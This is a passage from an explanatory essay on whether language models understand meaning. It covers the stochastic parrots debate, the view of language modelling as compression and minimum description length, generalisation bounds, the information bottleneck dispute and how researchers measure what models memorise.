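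They also considered whether O, given a great deal of text, could keep giving sensible answers without learning any meaning. They argued that people always have new things to talk about, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But that follows only if the sole alternative to understanding is memorizing a list of replies. The orbiting body in the first section also had infinitely many positions, and three numbers were enough to describe them all. If O found comparable regularities in talk about ropes, levers and weights, he could answer a message unlike any he had seen.

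The octopus still couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile, and by the paper's definition he still wouldn't know what the word means. But the argument in the thought experiment is that this gap in his knowledge would make his advice about the catapult and the bear useless. Someone could accept the definition and reject that inference, which later models could test.

### What a pure language model was not supposed to do

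Bender and Koller gave an unusually specific example. In an appendix, they prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations. Four gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other was a scene from a story with no number in it. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

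This was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In late May, OpenAI's researchers had described GPT-3, a much larger network trained on the same task of predicting the next token. With no solved examples in the prompt, it added two numbers below 100 correctly 77% of the time, and with fifty examples it was right every time. It did badly on longer sums, getting only about 9% of five-digit additions right even with examples.

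GPT-3 scored 77% without solved examples, so that result stands even if such examples are a kind of instruction and go beyond pure form. GPT-3 may have produced correct sums with no idea what a number is, but if so, arithmetic was never a test of meaning and the octopus can pass it.

Two other tests in the paper had more mixed results. In one, a language model is trained only on all the valid Java code on GitHub and then has to give the output of a program. Bender and Koller called this a ridiculous thing to ask, since code on its own doesn't show what happens when it runs. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues released CRUXEval, a set of 800 short functions in Python, another programming language. Code Llama 34B, which Meta had trained to predict text and code, gave the right output for 46% of them. Bender and Koller had recognised that a model might be able to learn from the unit tests in public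 code, which pair inputs with expected outputs. But they thought a developer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret these tests, which Meta did not do for Code Llama.

In the other test, a system learns from English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing linking the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Chatbots can now answer such questions, but their developers train them on pictures paired with words. The paper predicted that such pairs would help, so the chatbots' success is not evidence against it.

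Translation shows how hard it would be to refute Bender and Koller's general conclusion. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admitted that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict them, but added that it might instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This position is consistent, but if good translation, correct sums and working advice are all possible without meaning, the absence of meaning no longer implies that a machine will fail at any of them.

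The argument is also limited to systems trained only on text prediction. The 2020 paper explicitly allowed that photographs, records of interaction and data sets in which people had marked how sentences relate could all supply something beyond form. Most people first met language models through ChatGPT in late 2022, after its developers had trained it on human demonstrations and preferences. Whether that extra training supplies enough beyond form is debatable, and the 2020 argument does not settle it.

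### The stochastic parrots paper

The phrase "stochastic parrot", which made the argument famous, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely those forms are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

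That definition comes more than halfway through the paper, whose main subject is the question in its subtitle, *Can Language Models Be Too Big?* The authors worried about the energy and money that ever larger models consume, about text collections too large for anyone to document, and about the prejudices in those collections. They asked developers to consider the energy and money required before starting, and to collect only as much data as they could describe properly. The paper was well known before it was published, because Google had asked the authors it employed to withdraw it or remove their names, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, lost her job in the dispute.

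Bender and colleagues mostly relied on the 2020 paper for their argument about meaning, but they said more about the reader. People understand one another by guessing at what the other person knows, believes and wants. They do this even with a text by a stranger, and they can't easily stop when no person wrote the text. The coherence of a chatbot's paragraph is therefore "in the eye of the beholder", and readers can mistake the paragraph for a considered statement by someone who stands behind it.

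Bender and colleagues also had experimental evidence that high scores could mislead. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test that required it to pick the assumption linking a reason to a conclusion. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao added altered copies of the questions, with one part negated, so that no word favoured either answer. BERT's score fell to chance. It had been using words that gave away the answer, as Etzioni's science-test programs had with the iron bat. This is strong evidence about BERT on that test, but it can't establish that the next model will do the same. Bender and colleagues relied on it rather heavily when they wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in such systems.

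The practitioners of the mid-2010s had called machine learning mere statistics to calm people down. Bender and colleagues saw language models' lack of understanding as a reason for concern, since people would trust and spread text that nobody had meant. Michael Jordan had reasoned similarly about patterns in hospital data. Anyone who dismisses a worry about AI by saying "it's only a stochastic parrot" is reversing the argument the phrase came from.

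### A blurry JPEG of the web

Compression became the popular image of language models in February 2023, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* in The New Yorker. The essay opens with a photocopier fault that staff at a German construction company noticed in 2013 when they copied a house plan. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save memory, the machine had stored a single image for patches that looked alike and used it for all of them. The wrong numbers were legible, so nobody had an obvious reason to check the copy, as they would have if it had been smudged.

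Chiang suggested thinking of ChatGPT as a lossy copy of the text on the web. It keeps much of the information, as a JPEG does, but not the exact sequence of bits. When it fills a gap, it produces something plausible, which would explain why its made-up answers are so hard to spot. He thought the loss also made ChatGPT look clever, because it has to rephrase the text instead of reciting it, and a student who rephrases a textbook seems to understand it better than one who recites it.

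This is compression as storage, but Chiang also recognized another kind, which works by finding the rules behind the data. The best way to shrink a file of a million worked sums, for example, is to discover the rules of arithmetic and write a small calculator program, which can reproduce every sum in the file and any others. He accepted that a program that compressed text that well would deserve credit for some understanding. He didn't give GPT-3 that credit because it scored poorly on five-digit sums. Its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the one, although the web is full of explanations of how to do so.

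Chiang based his verdict on a measurement of one model, and it was reasonable for that model. But later models add five-digit numbers reliably, so by his own test they have found the rule for addition, or something that works as well. The JPEG image has lasted much better than the test that went with it. Researchers have also measured how much of their training text models store.

### A description or a hypothesis?

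As language models improved, people began to say that events had refuted the description of them as "stochastic parrots". Bender replied in May 2026 with a post titled *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, which makes three main points. The first is that the phrase describes what a language model is and was never a hypothesis about what one could do, so a new ability doesn't refute it. The second is that the objection that parrots only repeat is mistaken, because the word "stochastic" already allows for new output. The third is that models trained on images together with text may meet Bender's definition of understanding, though only in a thin way.

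The point about new output is fair. "Stochastic" refers to chance that follows a known distribution. *In defense of stochastic parrots* uses the example of a starting hand in poker, where nobody can predict the cards but anyone can work out how often each hand turns up. A dealer regularly deals hands that no one at the table has seen. But then the phrase "stochastic parrot" rules out very little, since a correct proof of a new theorem is also a sequence of tokens.

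The point about images agrees with what Bender and Koller wrote in 2020. If meaning links words to something outside language, a picture of a coconut next to the word "coconut" supplies a little of what the octopus lacked. The leading chatbots now accept pictures, so they may fall partly outside the definition that people still apply to them.

The most important claim is that "stochastic parrot" is a description. If it is not a prediction, evidence about what models can do cannot refute it, and Bender's critics have been arguing against the wrong claim. But then it also can't support forecasts such as "it will never do research" or "it will never be dangerous", because a description that fits equally well whatever the model does gives no reason to expect one outcome over another.

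Bender has at times used the same idea in ways that do seem to predict something. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* quotes her as calling the phrase "a way to make vivid" the notion that these systems don't understand, which is consistent with the 2026 reply. She went further in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She said that when a language model's output is correct, that is "just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives a random answer when shaken. Taken literally, this is false. The most common total of two numbers below 100 is 99, which comes up once in a hundred sums, so guessing could get no more than about 1% of them right. GPT-3 got 77%. Perhaps Bender meant that nothing in the system aims at the truth, as one might say that a stopped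 clock is right only by chance. That claim would be more defensible, but a Magic 8 ball is an odd way to illustrate it.

A footnote in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, January 2026) offers "an alternative hypothesis" to the claim that language models reason. Under this hypothesis, the system models how word forms are distributed in text, and the people who test it misinterpret the result as reasoning. The footnote isn't about the parrot phrase, but it makes a very similar claim and presents it as a hypothesis, which evidence can support or undermine. If it is right, performance should drop, as BERT's did, once testers remove the cues that a model could exploit without reasoning.

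In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues made a claim that looks even more testable. They wrote that a language model's text "is not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world", or any idea of what the reader is thinking. They reasoned that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine can't do this. That might explain a lack of communicative intent, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a network has built a model of the world, which one could in principle do from records, without a listener.

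Salvaggio (2026), a sympathetic reader, went through this passage line by line in October. He thought one could say that a language model has a model of "its own" world, a closed system of relations among words that reflects how people talk rather than how things are. On this reading, giving the model a live train timetable doesn't change much, because the state of the train reaches it as more text. Salvaggio found the remark about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because an industry now tunes these systems to suit an imagined reader.

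The sentence can therefore mean one of two things. It may mean that nothing inside the network represents the situation the text describes, such as where the pieces stand in a game. Researchers have looked for such representations. Or it may mean, as Salvaggio takes it, that whatever is inside the network has no direct contact with the world. No search inside the network could refute that claim, but it is much less surprising, and it doesn't obviously limit what the network can do with the text it receives.

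### What "only" leaves out

In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender took this as an attempt to defuse a description that was bad for his business. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, she argued that comparing people to computers belittles people, and quoted neuroscientists who believe the metaphor understates the mind's complexity. Many people who dislike the parrot phrase would agree with her about Altman's joke. A better objection to "it only predicts the next word" doesn't depend on people and language models being alike.

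Philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2024) call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that a higher-level description of a system is false because a lower-level one is true. An engineer could explain every segment on a pocket calculator's display in terms of voltages, without mentioning a number. It would still be wrong to conclude that the calculator doesn't add, because the voltages change in step with the numbers they stand for.

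"Predicts the next word" also leaves out how the network arrives at its prediction. It describes only the form of the output and the quantity that training improved. A network could continue "48 plus 76 equals" by recalling that exact line from a web page, by averaging over similar lines, or by adding. All three methods are next-word prediction, but they will perform very differently on a sum that nobody has written down.

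The best reply is that the objection shows that a system which predicts words might also reason, but gives no grounds for believing that it does. Sometimes the lower-level description is complete. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, followed a rule to respond to a message containing "everybody" with "Who in particular are you thinking of?" People confided in it, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. But ELIZA was not curious about its users, and pointing to the rule is a good way to show that. Bender holds that today's chatbots are more complicated but are "also only manipulating linguistic form".

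Bender and Koller don't commit the fallacy either. They gave a reason for concluding that the model lacks meaning that is separate from the fact that it predicts words: the data leave out what the words are about. "Only" is shorthand for that reason, and someone who rejects the conclusion has to find fault with the reason.

With ELIZA, though, one can read the rules and see that they account for everything it does. Nobody can read a large language model's parameters that way, so the claim that it only matches forms needs evidence just as much as the claim that it reasons. Bender puts the burden of proof on those who say that language models understand. In a public debate in March 2025, reported in CHM's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she called this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and complained that companies hide the training data needed to check it. Her opponent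 was Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. He didn't think that benchmark scores demonstrate understanding either. He thought one has to question the system and find out how deep it can go.

Bender's complaint about hidden data is serious, because a correct answer is poor evidence of reasoning if the same answer was in the training text. But without the data, outsiders also can't show that a model copied its answer. They can still invent problems that are not on the web, remove the giveaway words from a test, or look inside the network for signs of the calculation. Niven and Kao removed the giveaway words from a test of BERT and showed that, on that test, BERT had relied only on those words.

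## Is compression the opposite of learning?

Ted Chiang pointed out that the best way to shrink a file of sums is to find the rules of arithmetic. Statisticians and information theorists have been developing a general form of this idea since the 1960s. In their theory, learning from data is almost the same task as finding a short description of the data, and the loss function that engineers use to train language models measures the length of such a description.

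### How a prediction becomes a number of bits

Suppose someone sends a text as ones and zeros, and only four words can come next. Two bits are enough to identify the next word. But if the words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 take only 1.75 bits on average, and the receiver can still tell where each code ends.

Not every word can have a short code. Once 0 stands for a word, no other code can begin with 0, so that word takes up half of all possible bit strings. A code of L bits takes up a share of 2^−L, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. Probabilities can't either, and the average length is shortest when each word's share equals its probability p. Setting 2^−L equal to p gives

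L = −log₂ p

This is the loss function for predicting the next word, so the loss of about 1.2 for "all" in Jurafsky and Martin's example is also a length in bits.

A single word can't have a code of 1.2 bits, but arithmetic coding avoids this problem by coding a whole passage at once, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The computer divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first words in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual word, divides that part among the possible next words, and so on. The width of the last interval equals the model's probability for the whole passage, and the computer writes down a binary fraction inside that interval. The result is at most a couple of bits longer than the sum of the losses. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the words.

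Adding up the log-loss over a text therefore gives the size of the compressed file, so lowering the loss shortens the file. Training a language model means training a compressor, even if no one uses it to compress anything.

Overconfidence makes the file longer too. Suppose a phrase continues with "all" nine times in ten and with "the" otherwise. A model that gives each word a 50% probability uses 1 bit per word. A model with the right probabilities uses 0.47 bits on average, but one that gives "all" a 99% probability uses 0.68, because "the" then takes many more bits to encode when it occurs.

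This doesn't yet distinguish learning from memorising. A model that had memorised a novel could give every next word a probability of 1, so sending the novel would take no bits. But the receiver would need the model, which would contain the novel.

### Counting the rule as well as the data

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, deals with this by charging for the model too. The best model is the one that minimises

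(bits to describe the model) + (bits to describe the data with its help)

For the orbiting body, describing the observations with the circle takes its three numbers plus a few bits per observation for the small errors. The polynomial has no errors to record, but it needs about as many coefficients as there are observations, so its description is no shorter than the original data. The circle is therefore the better choice under the principle.

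Ray Solomonoff had proposed a more ambitious version in 1964. Imagine every computer program that could predict a sequence. Give each program q a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and average their predictions with those weights. The average S then satisfies, for any data x,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

because S(x) already includes program q's own contribution. The left side is the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor, and the right side is the total loss of program q plus its length. If some program of 1,000 bits predicts the weather very well, Solomonoff's predictor will lose at most 1,000 bits more than that program, over a day or over a million years. It must therefore soon be predicting almost as well, although nobody told it which program to use. No real computer can run it, since that would mean trying every possible program. It serves as an ideal, and in this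 ideal, learning consists of favouring short programs that fit.

Neural networks seem to do badly by these standards. The parameters of the textbook's cat-and-dog network take up about 24,000 times as many bits as its training labels, yet the network labelled most unseen photographs correctly. Either short descriptions have little to do with generalisation, or the size of the parameter file is a poor measure of the description's length.

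*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of compression that doesn't count the parameter file. In its setup, Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of pictures. Both have the pictures, the same untrained network and the same training program. Alice sends a first block of labels, at about one bit each if there are two classes. They both train the network on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, which takes fewer bits if the network has learned something that applies to it. They continue until Bob has all the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent any of its parameters.

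Statisticians call this a prequential code. Yang and colleagues took its total length and subtracted the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the finished network, to estimate how many bits the network itself had taken from the training labels. On two standard collections of small photographs, networks with higher estimates had larger gaps between training and test performance, with correlations above 0.9.

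### Sixty words in six classes

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, invented a language simple enough for someone to work out the exact number of bits. It has 60 words, ten in each of six classes (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every sentence has six words, in the order UABCDE or ABCDEU. The words mean nothing, and nobody tells the network that there are classes.

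A network that has learned nothing gives all 60 words the same probability at every position, so a sentence costs

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

A network that had found the classes and the grammar would need one bit to choose between the two patterns, and then enough bits to pick one word out of ten at each position:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits

The 14.51 bits saved come entirely from the classes and their order, so the saving is the same for every grammatical sentence, including those the network has never seen. The grammar allows two million sentences, and Wang and colleagues trained their networks on one million of them. A network that had memorised exactly which sentences were in the training set could save only one further bit on each, and what it had memorised would be useless for the other million.

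In this language, the network can handle a new sentence only because it has sorted the words into classes. A particular B word may never have followed a particular A word in the training data, but that A word has appeared before other B words, and that B word after other A words. Yet people who said that machine learning only sorts things into classes meant that it did something less than learning.

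Early in training, the number of bits needed to encode a sentence fell towards 20.93 in all three networks that Wang and colleagues tested, with training sentences and unseen ones falling together. The smallest network stayed there. In the larger two, training sentences later took fewer than 20.93 bits, which knowledge of the grammar cannot explain, while the number for unseen sentences rose again. The largest network learned the grammar and then partly lost it by memorising, and by the end of training it gave almost every sampled training sentence a higher probability than almost every unseen one.

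The researchers also studied how a network represents word classes, using a similar language in which M words always come before N words, and P words before Q words. A network represents each word as a point in a many-dimensional space. They fed it points that belonged to no word, moving in small steps from the centre of the M words to the centre of the P words. After some training, the network predicted an N word after points near M and a Q word after points near P, and its predictions changed smoothly in between. Each class had become a region of the space, so the network could treat a new point in that region as a member of the class. In the largest network this pattern later disappeared, and the network no longer predicted an N word even after the exact centre of the M words.

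The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a network trained only to shorten its code can find classes that nobody labelled, and that the code for the training data keeps getting shorter after the useful learning is over. A large commercial model may not lose its knowledge of grammar in the same way. These networks were all tiny, and they were trained on the same million sentences 128 times without the usual guards against memorising. Real languages also have exceptions, ambiguities and overlapping classes.

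In this language, the limit for honest prediction is known to be 20.93 bits. Ordinary text must have a limit too, because writers often have a free choice of what to say next, but nobody knows exactly what it is. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports that on Wikipedia text, the common compression program gzip needs 2.58 bits per byte and a fairly small language model needs 0.85. On a different and harder collection, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs 0.54. Badger and Neligeorge estimated the limit for each token separately, and found that models generalised better if training did not push the loss below it.

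### A text model that compressed photographs

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested how well large language models compress data. They gave greyscale patches of photographs and snippets of recorded speech to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on web pages, books and code. Chinchilla shrank the photographs to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4% according to the paper's abstract, or to 48.0% and 21.0% according to its detailed results. By either set of figures, it did better than the formats designed for such data, since PNG shrank the photographs to 58.5% and FLAC shrank the speech to 30.3%.

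Chinchilla's parameters didn't change during the test. The model picked up regularities from the first part of each patch and used them to predict the rest, so compression improved as the patch went on. A store of text could not do this, because the photographs and recordings weren't text.

These figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, with seven billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. It compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, or 1,408.9% with the model included. At the same rate, Llama 2 would have to compress about 60 gigabytes of similar text before it saved any space compared with gzip.

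Fourteen gigabytes is the size of only one way of writing the model down, so this result doesn't by itself refute the view that language models have found a short description of language. Delétang and colleagues pointed out that a prequential code would count the training program instead of the parameters. They didn't use one because both sender and receiver would have to train the model.

Models that compress text better also tend to do better on other tasks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many bits per character 31 models needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They then gave the models 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher on average, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each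 area. Test scores are a narrow basis for the word "intelligence" in the title, and the result covers models before developers tune them to answer requests. It is still evidence against the view that compression is the opposite of learning.

### Why a short rule is unlikely to fit by luck

The theory of generalisation gives a precise answer to Michael Jordan's worry that some of a billion possible rules will fit a hospital's twenty patients by chance, and the answer depends on code length. The result belongs to a family that researchers call PAC-Bayes bounds. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, state it in this form:

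R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Here h is the rule, R̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples, and R(h) is its expected loss on new examples from the same source. L(h) is the length of the rule's code in bits, and Δ is the largest possible loss on one example. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The bound follows from a short argument. A single rule picked in advance has a chance of at most e^(−2nε²/Δ²) of looking better on the training examples than it really is by more than ε. With many rules to choose from, the guarantee must hold for all of them at once, so each rule with an L-bit code gets a share δ × 2^−L of the permitted risk of error. These shares add up to at most δ, for the same reason that codes cannot all be short. Setting e^(−2nε²/Δ²) equal to the share and solving for ε gives the square-root term. There are very few short rules,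 so one of them is unlikely to fit the examples by luck.

It takes about 30 bits to name one of Jordan's billion rules. If the rule is right about all twenty patients, and δ is 5%, the bound guarantees only that it will be wrong about no more than 77% of new ones, which is too weak to be useful. If the same rule were right about all of 2,000 patients, the bound would guarantee an error below 8%. For the cat-and-dog network, with 48 million bits and 2,000 photographs, the formula gives a maximum error of more than 9,000%. A code that long guarantees nothing, though the network may still be accurate. To learn more from the formula, someone has to find a shorter description of the same network.

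### Describing a network by the corrections it needs

Qiu and colleagues published such a method in July 2026. A prequential code already avoids encoding the parameters, but it has to reproduce the exact training text, including every arbitrary word choice that taught the model nothing. Their requential code doesn't have to encode the parameters or reproduce the exact text.

The method uses two models. The teacher trains on real data in the usual way. The student, which is the model they want to describe, trains only on text that it has generated itself:

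1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate texts, using a random number generator with a known starting point.
2. The teacher accepts one of them, by a rule that makes the accepted texts follow the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's.
3. The student trains on the accepted text, and the sender records only its number.
4. They repeat this until training ends.

Somebody who has the untrained student, the random number generator and the list of numbers can repeat the whole process and obtain the same trained student. They need neither the teacher nor the real data. The cost of each step is roughly

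KL(Q‖P) = the average of log₂ [Q(x) / P(x)]

over texts x from the teacher, where Q is the probability the teacher gives a text and P is the student's. If the two agree, the student's first candidate will do, and the step costs almost nothing. If the teacher typically gives texts four times the probability that the student does, it costs about two bits. The code therefore records only what the student still had to learn from the teacher.

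For models with 100 million parameters, this took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even with a hundredfold increase in parameters. They attribute this to larger models learning more from each example, so the student needs less correction during training. Part of the advantage comes from computation, because decoding a larger model takes more work, which the code length doesn't include. Even so, the finding undermines the natural assumption that a larger model must contain a more complicated rule.

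For language models, they use a bound that applies to a slightly smoothed version of the predictions:

R ≤ R̂ + C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ measures how much the loss varies. C is, apart from a small correction, the length of the model's code divided by the number of training tokens, in the same units as the loss. If C is small, the model can't do much worse on new text than it did in training. A common training recipe uses twenty tokens per parameter. At four bits per parameter, as in the best earlier bounds, that gives a C of about 0.14. Qiu and colleagues reduced the code to around one bit per parameter, which makes C about 0.035. The bits per parameter kept falling as the models grew, so the guarantee became tighter.

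The same calculation gave a sensible account of overfitting. When they trained a model repeatedly on 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code grew faster than the loss fell, so the guarantee was best after about one pass. They also found that a model trained on random strings has a short code, because there is nothing in them to learn, and so does a model trained on a trivially repeating string. Models trained on images had longer codes, and models trained on text had the longest. Code length therefore roughly measures how much structure the model found rather than how much data it saw.

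The guarantee covers the student, but the models that companies deploy are closer to the teacher. The code also counts everything the student learned, including what it later forgot, so the true figure may be lower still. Finding the right candidate would take so long that the method can currently be used to measure a model's compressed size but isn't a practical way to send the model.

### Similar data and consistent errors

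These bounds assume that training and test examples come independently from the same source. One of Delétang and colleagues' smaller models, a network of 3.2 million parameters trained only on Wikipedia, illustrates what can happen otherwise. It compressed other Wikipedia text to 17% of its size but more than doubled the size of photographs and speech. Andriy Burkov limited his formula to similar data, and the theory supports that limit. Chinchilla did far better on the same photographs, though no bound guaranteed this.

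It also matters whether the training examples are independent, because repetition can make memorising them shorten the total description. In Wang and colleagues' language, each sequence ABCDE in the training set appeared twenty times, with different U words before or after it. There are 100,000 possible sequences, so a list of which ones had appeared would take 100,000 bits, one yes or no for each, but would save about a million bits on the training sentences. Memorising the list therefore makes the total description shorter, although it ruins the predictions for everything else.

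A short code also doesn't have to describe the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, whereas copying the frequencies would have given it 50%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the model gave the correct solution 48.8%, and the smaller models showed no preference for it either. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because a consistent mistake is as easy to describe as the truth.

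But Krestnikov tried twice to confirm that compression was the cause, and failed both times. In one attempt, he made the false rule longer and longer, which should have put it at a growing disadvantage, but the share of the correct solution did not rise. One kind of false rule also did somewhat worse against the correct one for reasons he could not explain. The experiment is good evidence that prediction alone doesn't filter out consistent falsehoods, but weak evidence about why.

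A short code is strong evidence of learning in Mitchell's sense of improving at a task, but it can't settle whether a network understands what words refer to. The words in Wang and colleagues' language don't refer to anything, so a network that reaches 20.93 bits has learned everything there is to learn about them without learning any meanings in Bender and Koller's sense.

### The information bottleneck dispute

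One theory went further and tried to explain the success of deep learning by a kind of compression that takes place inside the network. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured how much each layer retains about the input and how much about the correct label. The measure is mutual information, written I(X;T), which is the number of bits that knowing T tells you about X on average. A good layer T should forget what it can about the picture X and keep what matters for the label Y, so it should minimise

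I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how much the label matters. They call this trade-off the information bottleneck.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 4,096 artificial patterns. They reported that the layers gained information about the labels during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of the training steps and believed it largely explained why deep learning doesn't overfit.

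Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got the same result. The artificial neurons in the original networks each transformed their input with tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. The compression phase disappeared when the researchers switched to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is much more common in practice.

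The compression came partly from how it was measured. In a network without noise, a layer's exact output usually identifies the input, so the mutual information between them is infinite. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins between −1 and 1. As training makes the parameters larger, the outputs of tanh neurons move towards −1 and 1, until nearly all of them fall in the outermost bins. The measured information then drops to about one bit per neuron, even though the network does no binning. Saxe and colleagues also found that networks could generalise without compressing or compress without generalising, and that the same compression appeared when they removed the randomness from training.

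Their tests did support one part of the idea. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the network lost information about them, but it did so while learning the labels, not in a later phase.

Another problem was with the bottleneck measure itself. *Information theory holds surprises for machine learning* (2019), a Santa Fe Institute release, reports work by Artemy Kolchinsky and colleagues on tasks where each picture has exactly one right label. The measure counts how many groups remain, regardless of what is in them. According to Brendan Tracey, one of the researchers, grouping martini glasses with Labradors scores as well as grouping them with champagne flutes.

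Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the measurement problem by training 375 networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, which makes the information finite. They used only layers narrow enough to measure reliably, which means about ten neurons for 10,000 test pictures. Most of the networks did compress. In one that classified handwritten digits, a layer ended up producing little more than ten distinct patterns, about one for each digit. But compression wasn't consistently associated with better performance on new data, and the relationship varied with the task, the network's design and the methods used to prevent memorising.

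Researchers have since returned to the theory in work on language models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tracked the language model OLMo2 7B through its training, using saved versions that its developers had released, and found a phase of expansion followed by slow compression. Across six families of models, the models closer to the ideal trade-off scored better on standard tests. However, Conklin and colleagues had to estimate the information with a smoothed form of binning, so some of the old doubts about measurement apply. A correlation between models also doesn't establish that compression made any of them better.

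Forgetting the input can't explain generalisation by itself. A network could memorise the label of each training photograph and keep only "cat" or "dog" in its last hidden layer. That layer would hold a single bit from each picture, which is as compressed as it could usefully be, yet the network would fail on new pictures. All the complexity would be in the rule that turns the picture into the bit. Later versions of the theory therefore add a term for how much the rule depends on the training data, and Yang and colleagues proved that this term can't exceed the expected number of bits needed to describe the network's parameters.

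## How much of their training data do models store?

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how easily a network can memorise. They replaced every label in a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs, sorted into ten classes such as frogs and aeroplanes, with one drawn at random. This left no pattern linking pictures to labels for a network to learn. Ordinary image classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. They could even fit random labels when the researchers replaced the photographs with random dots.

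One of the same networks, trained on the true labels, also scored 100% on its training pictures but got more than 85% of new ones right. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence of learning. Like the cat-and-dog network, this one had far more room in its parameters than the labels needed.

Because the experiment tested networks on data with nothing to learn, it doesn't show how much they memorise when there is something to learn. That amount matters for the most literal version of the claim that machine learning is only compression, in which a model is a reduced copy of its data.

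### Telling memorisation from generalisation

Researchers can test whether a language model has memorised a training text by giving it the beginning, usually 50 tokens, and checking whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a correct continuation doesn't prove memorisation. A model can complete a sum it has never seen, or repeat the word "cat" a thousand times because someone asked it to. A failure proves little as well, because the model might have reproduced the text if given a longer opening.

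Another test, membership inference, uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, this worked almost perfectly on models that could not reproduce any of the texts, so a model can evidently store some information about a text without storing enough to reproduce it.

Morris and colleagues' own measure uses code length. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. In practice, the number of bits the trained model has memorised about a text x is

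log₂ [p_trained(x) / p_reference(x)]

or zero if that is negative. Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in a thousand. The trained model has then memorised log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of that sentence. If both models can do arithmetic, both give the right answer to a sum a high probability, and little or nothing counts as memorised.

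The result depends on the reference model. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used one trained on a larger collection that included the same texts. A passage that both models had memorised would count as general knowledge, so the measure can miss memorisation of very well-known texts.

### Bits per parameter

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Because the tokens are random, a model cannot generalise from one sequence to another, and any saving in code length must come from memorisation.

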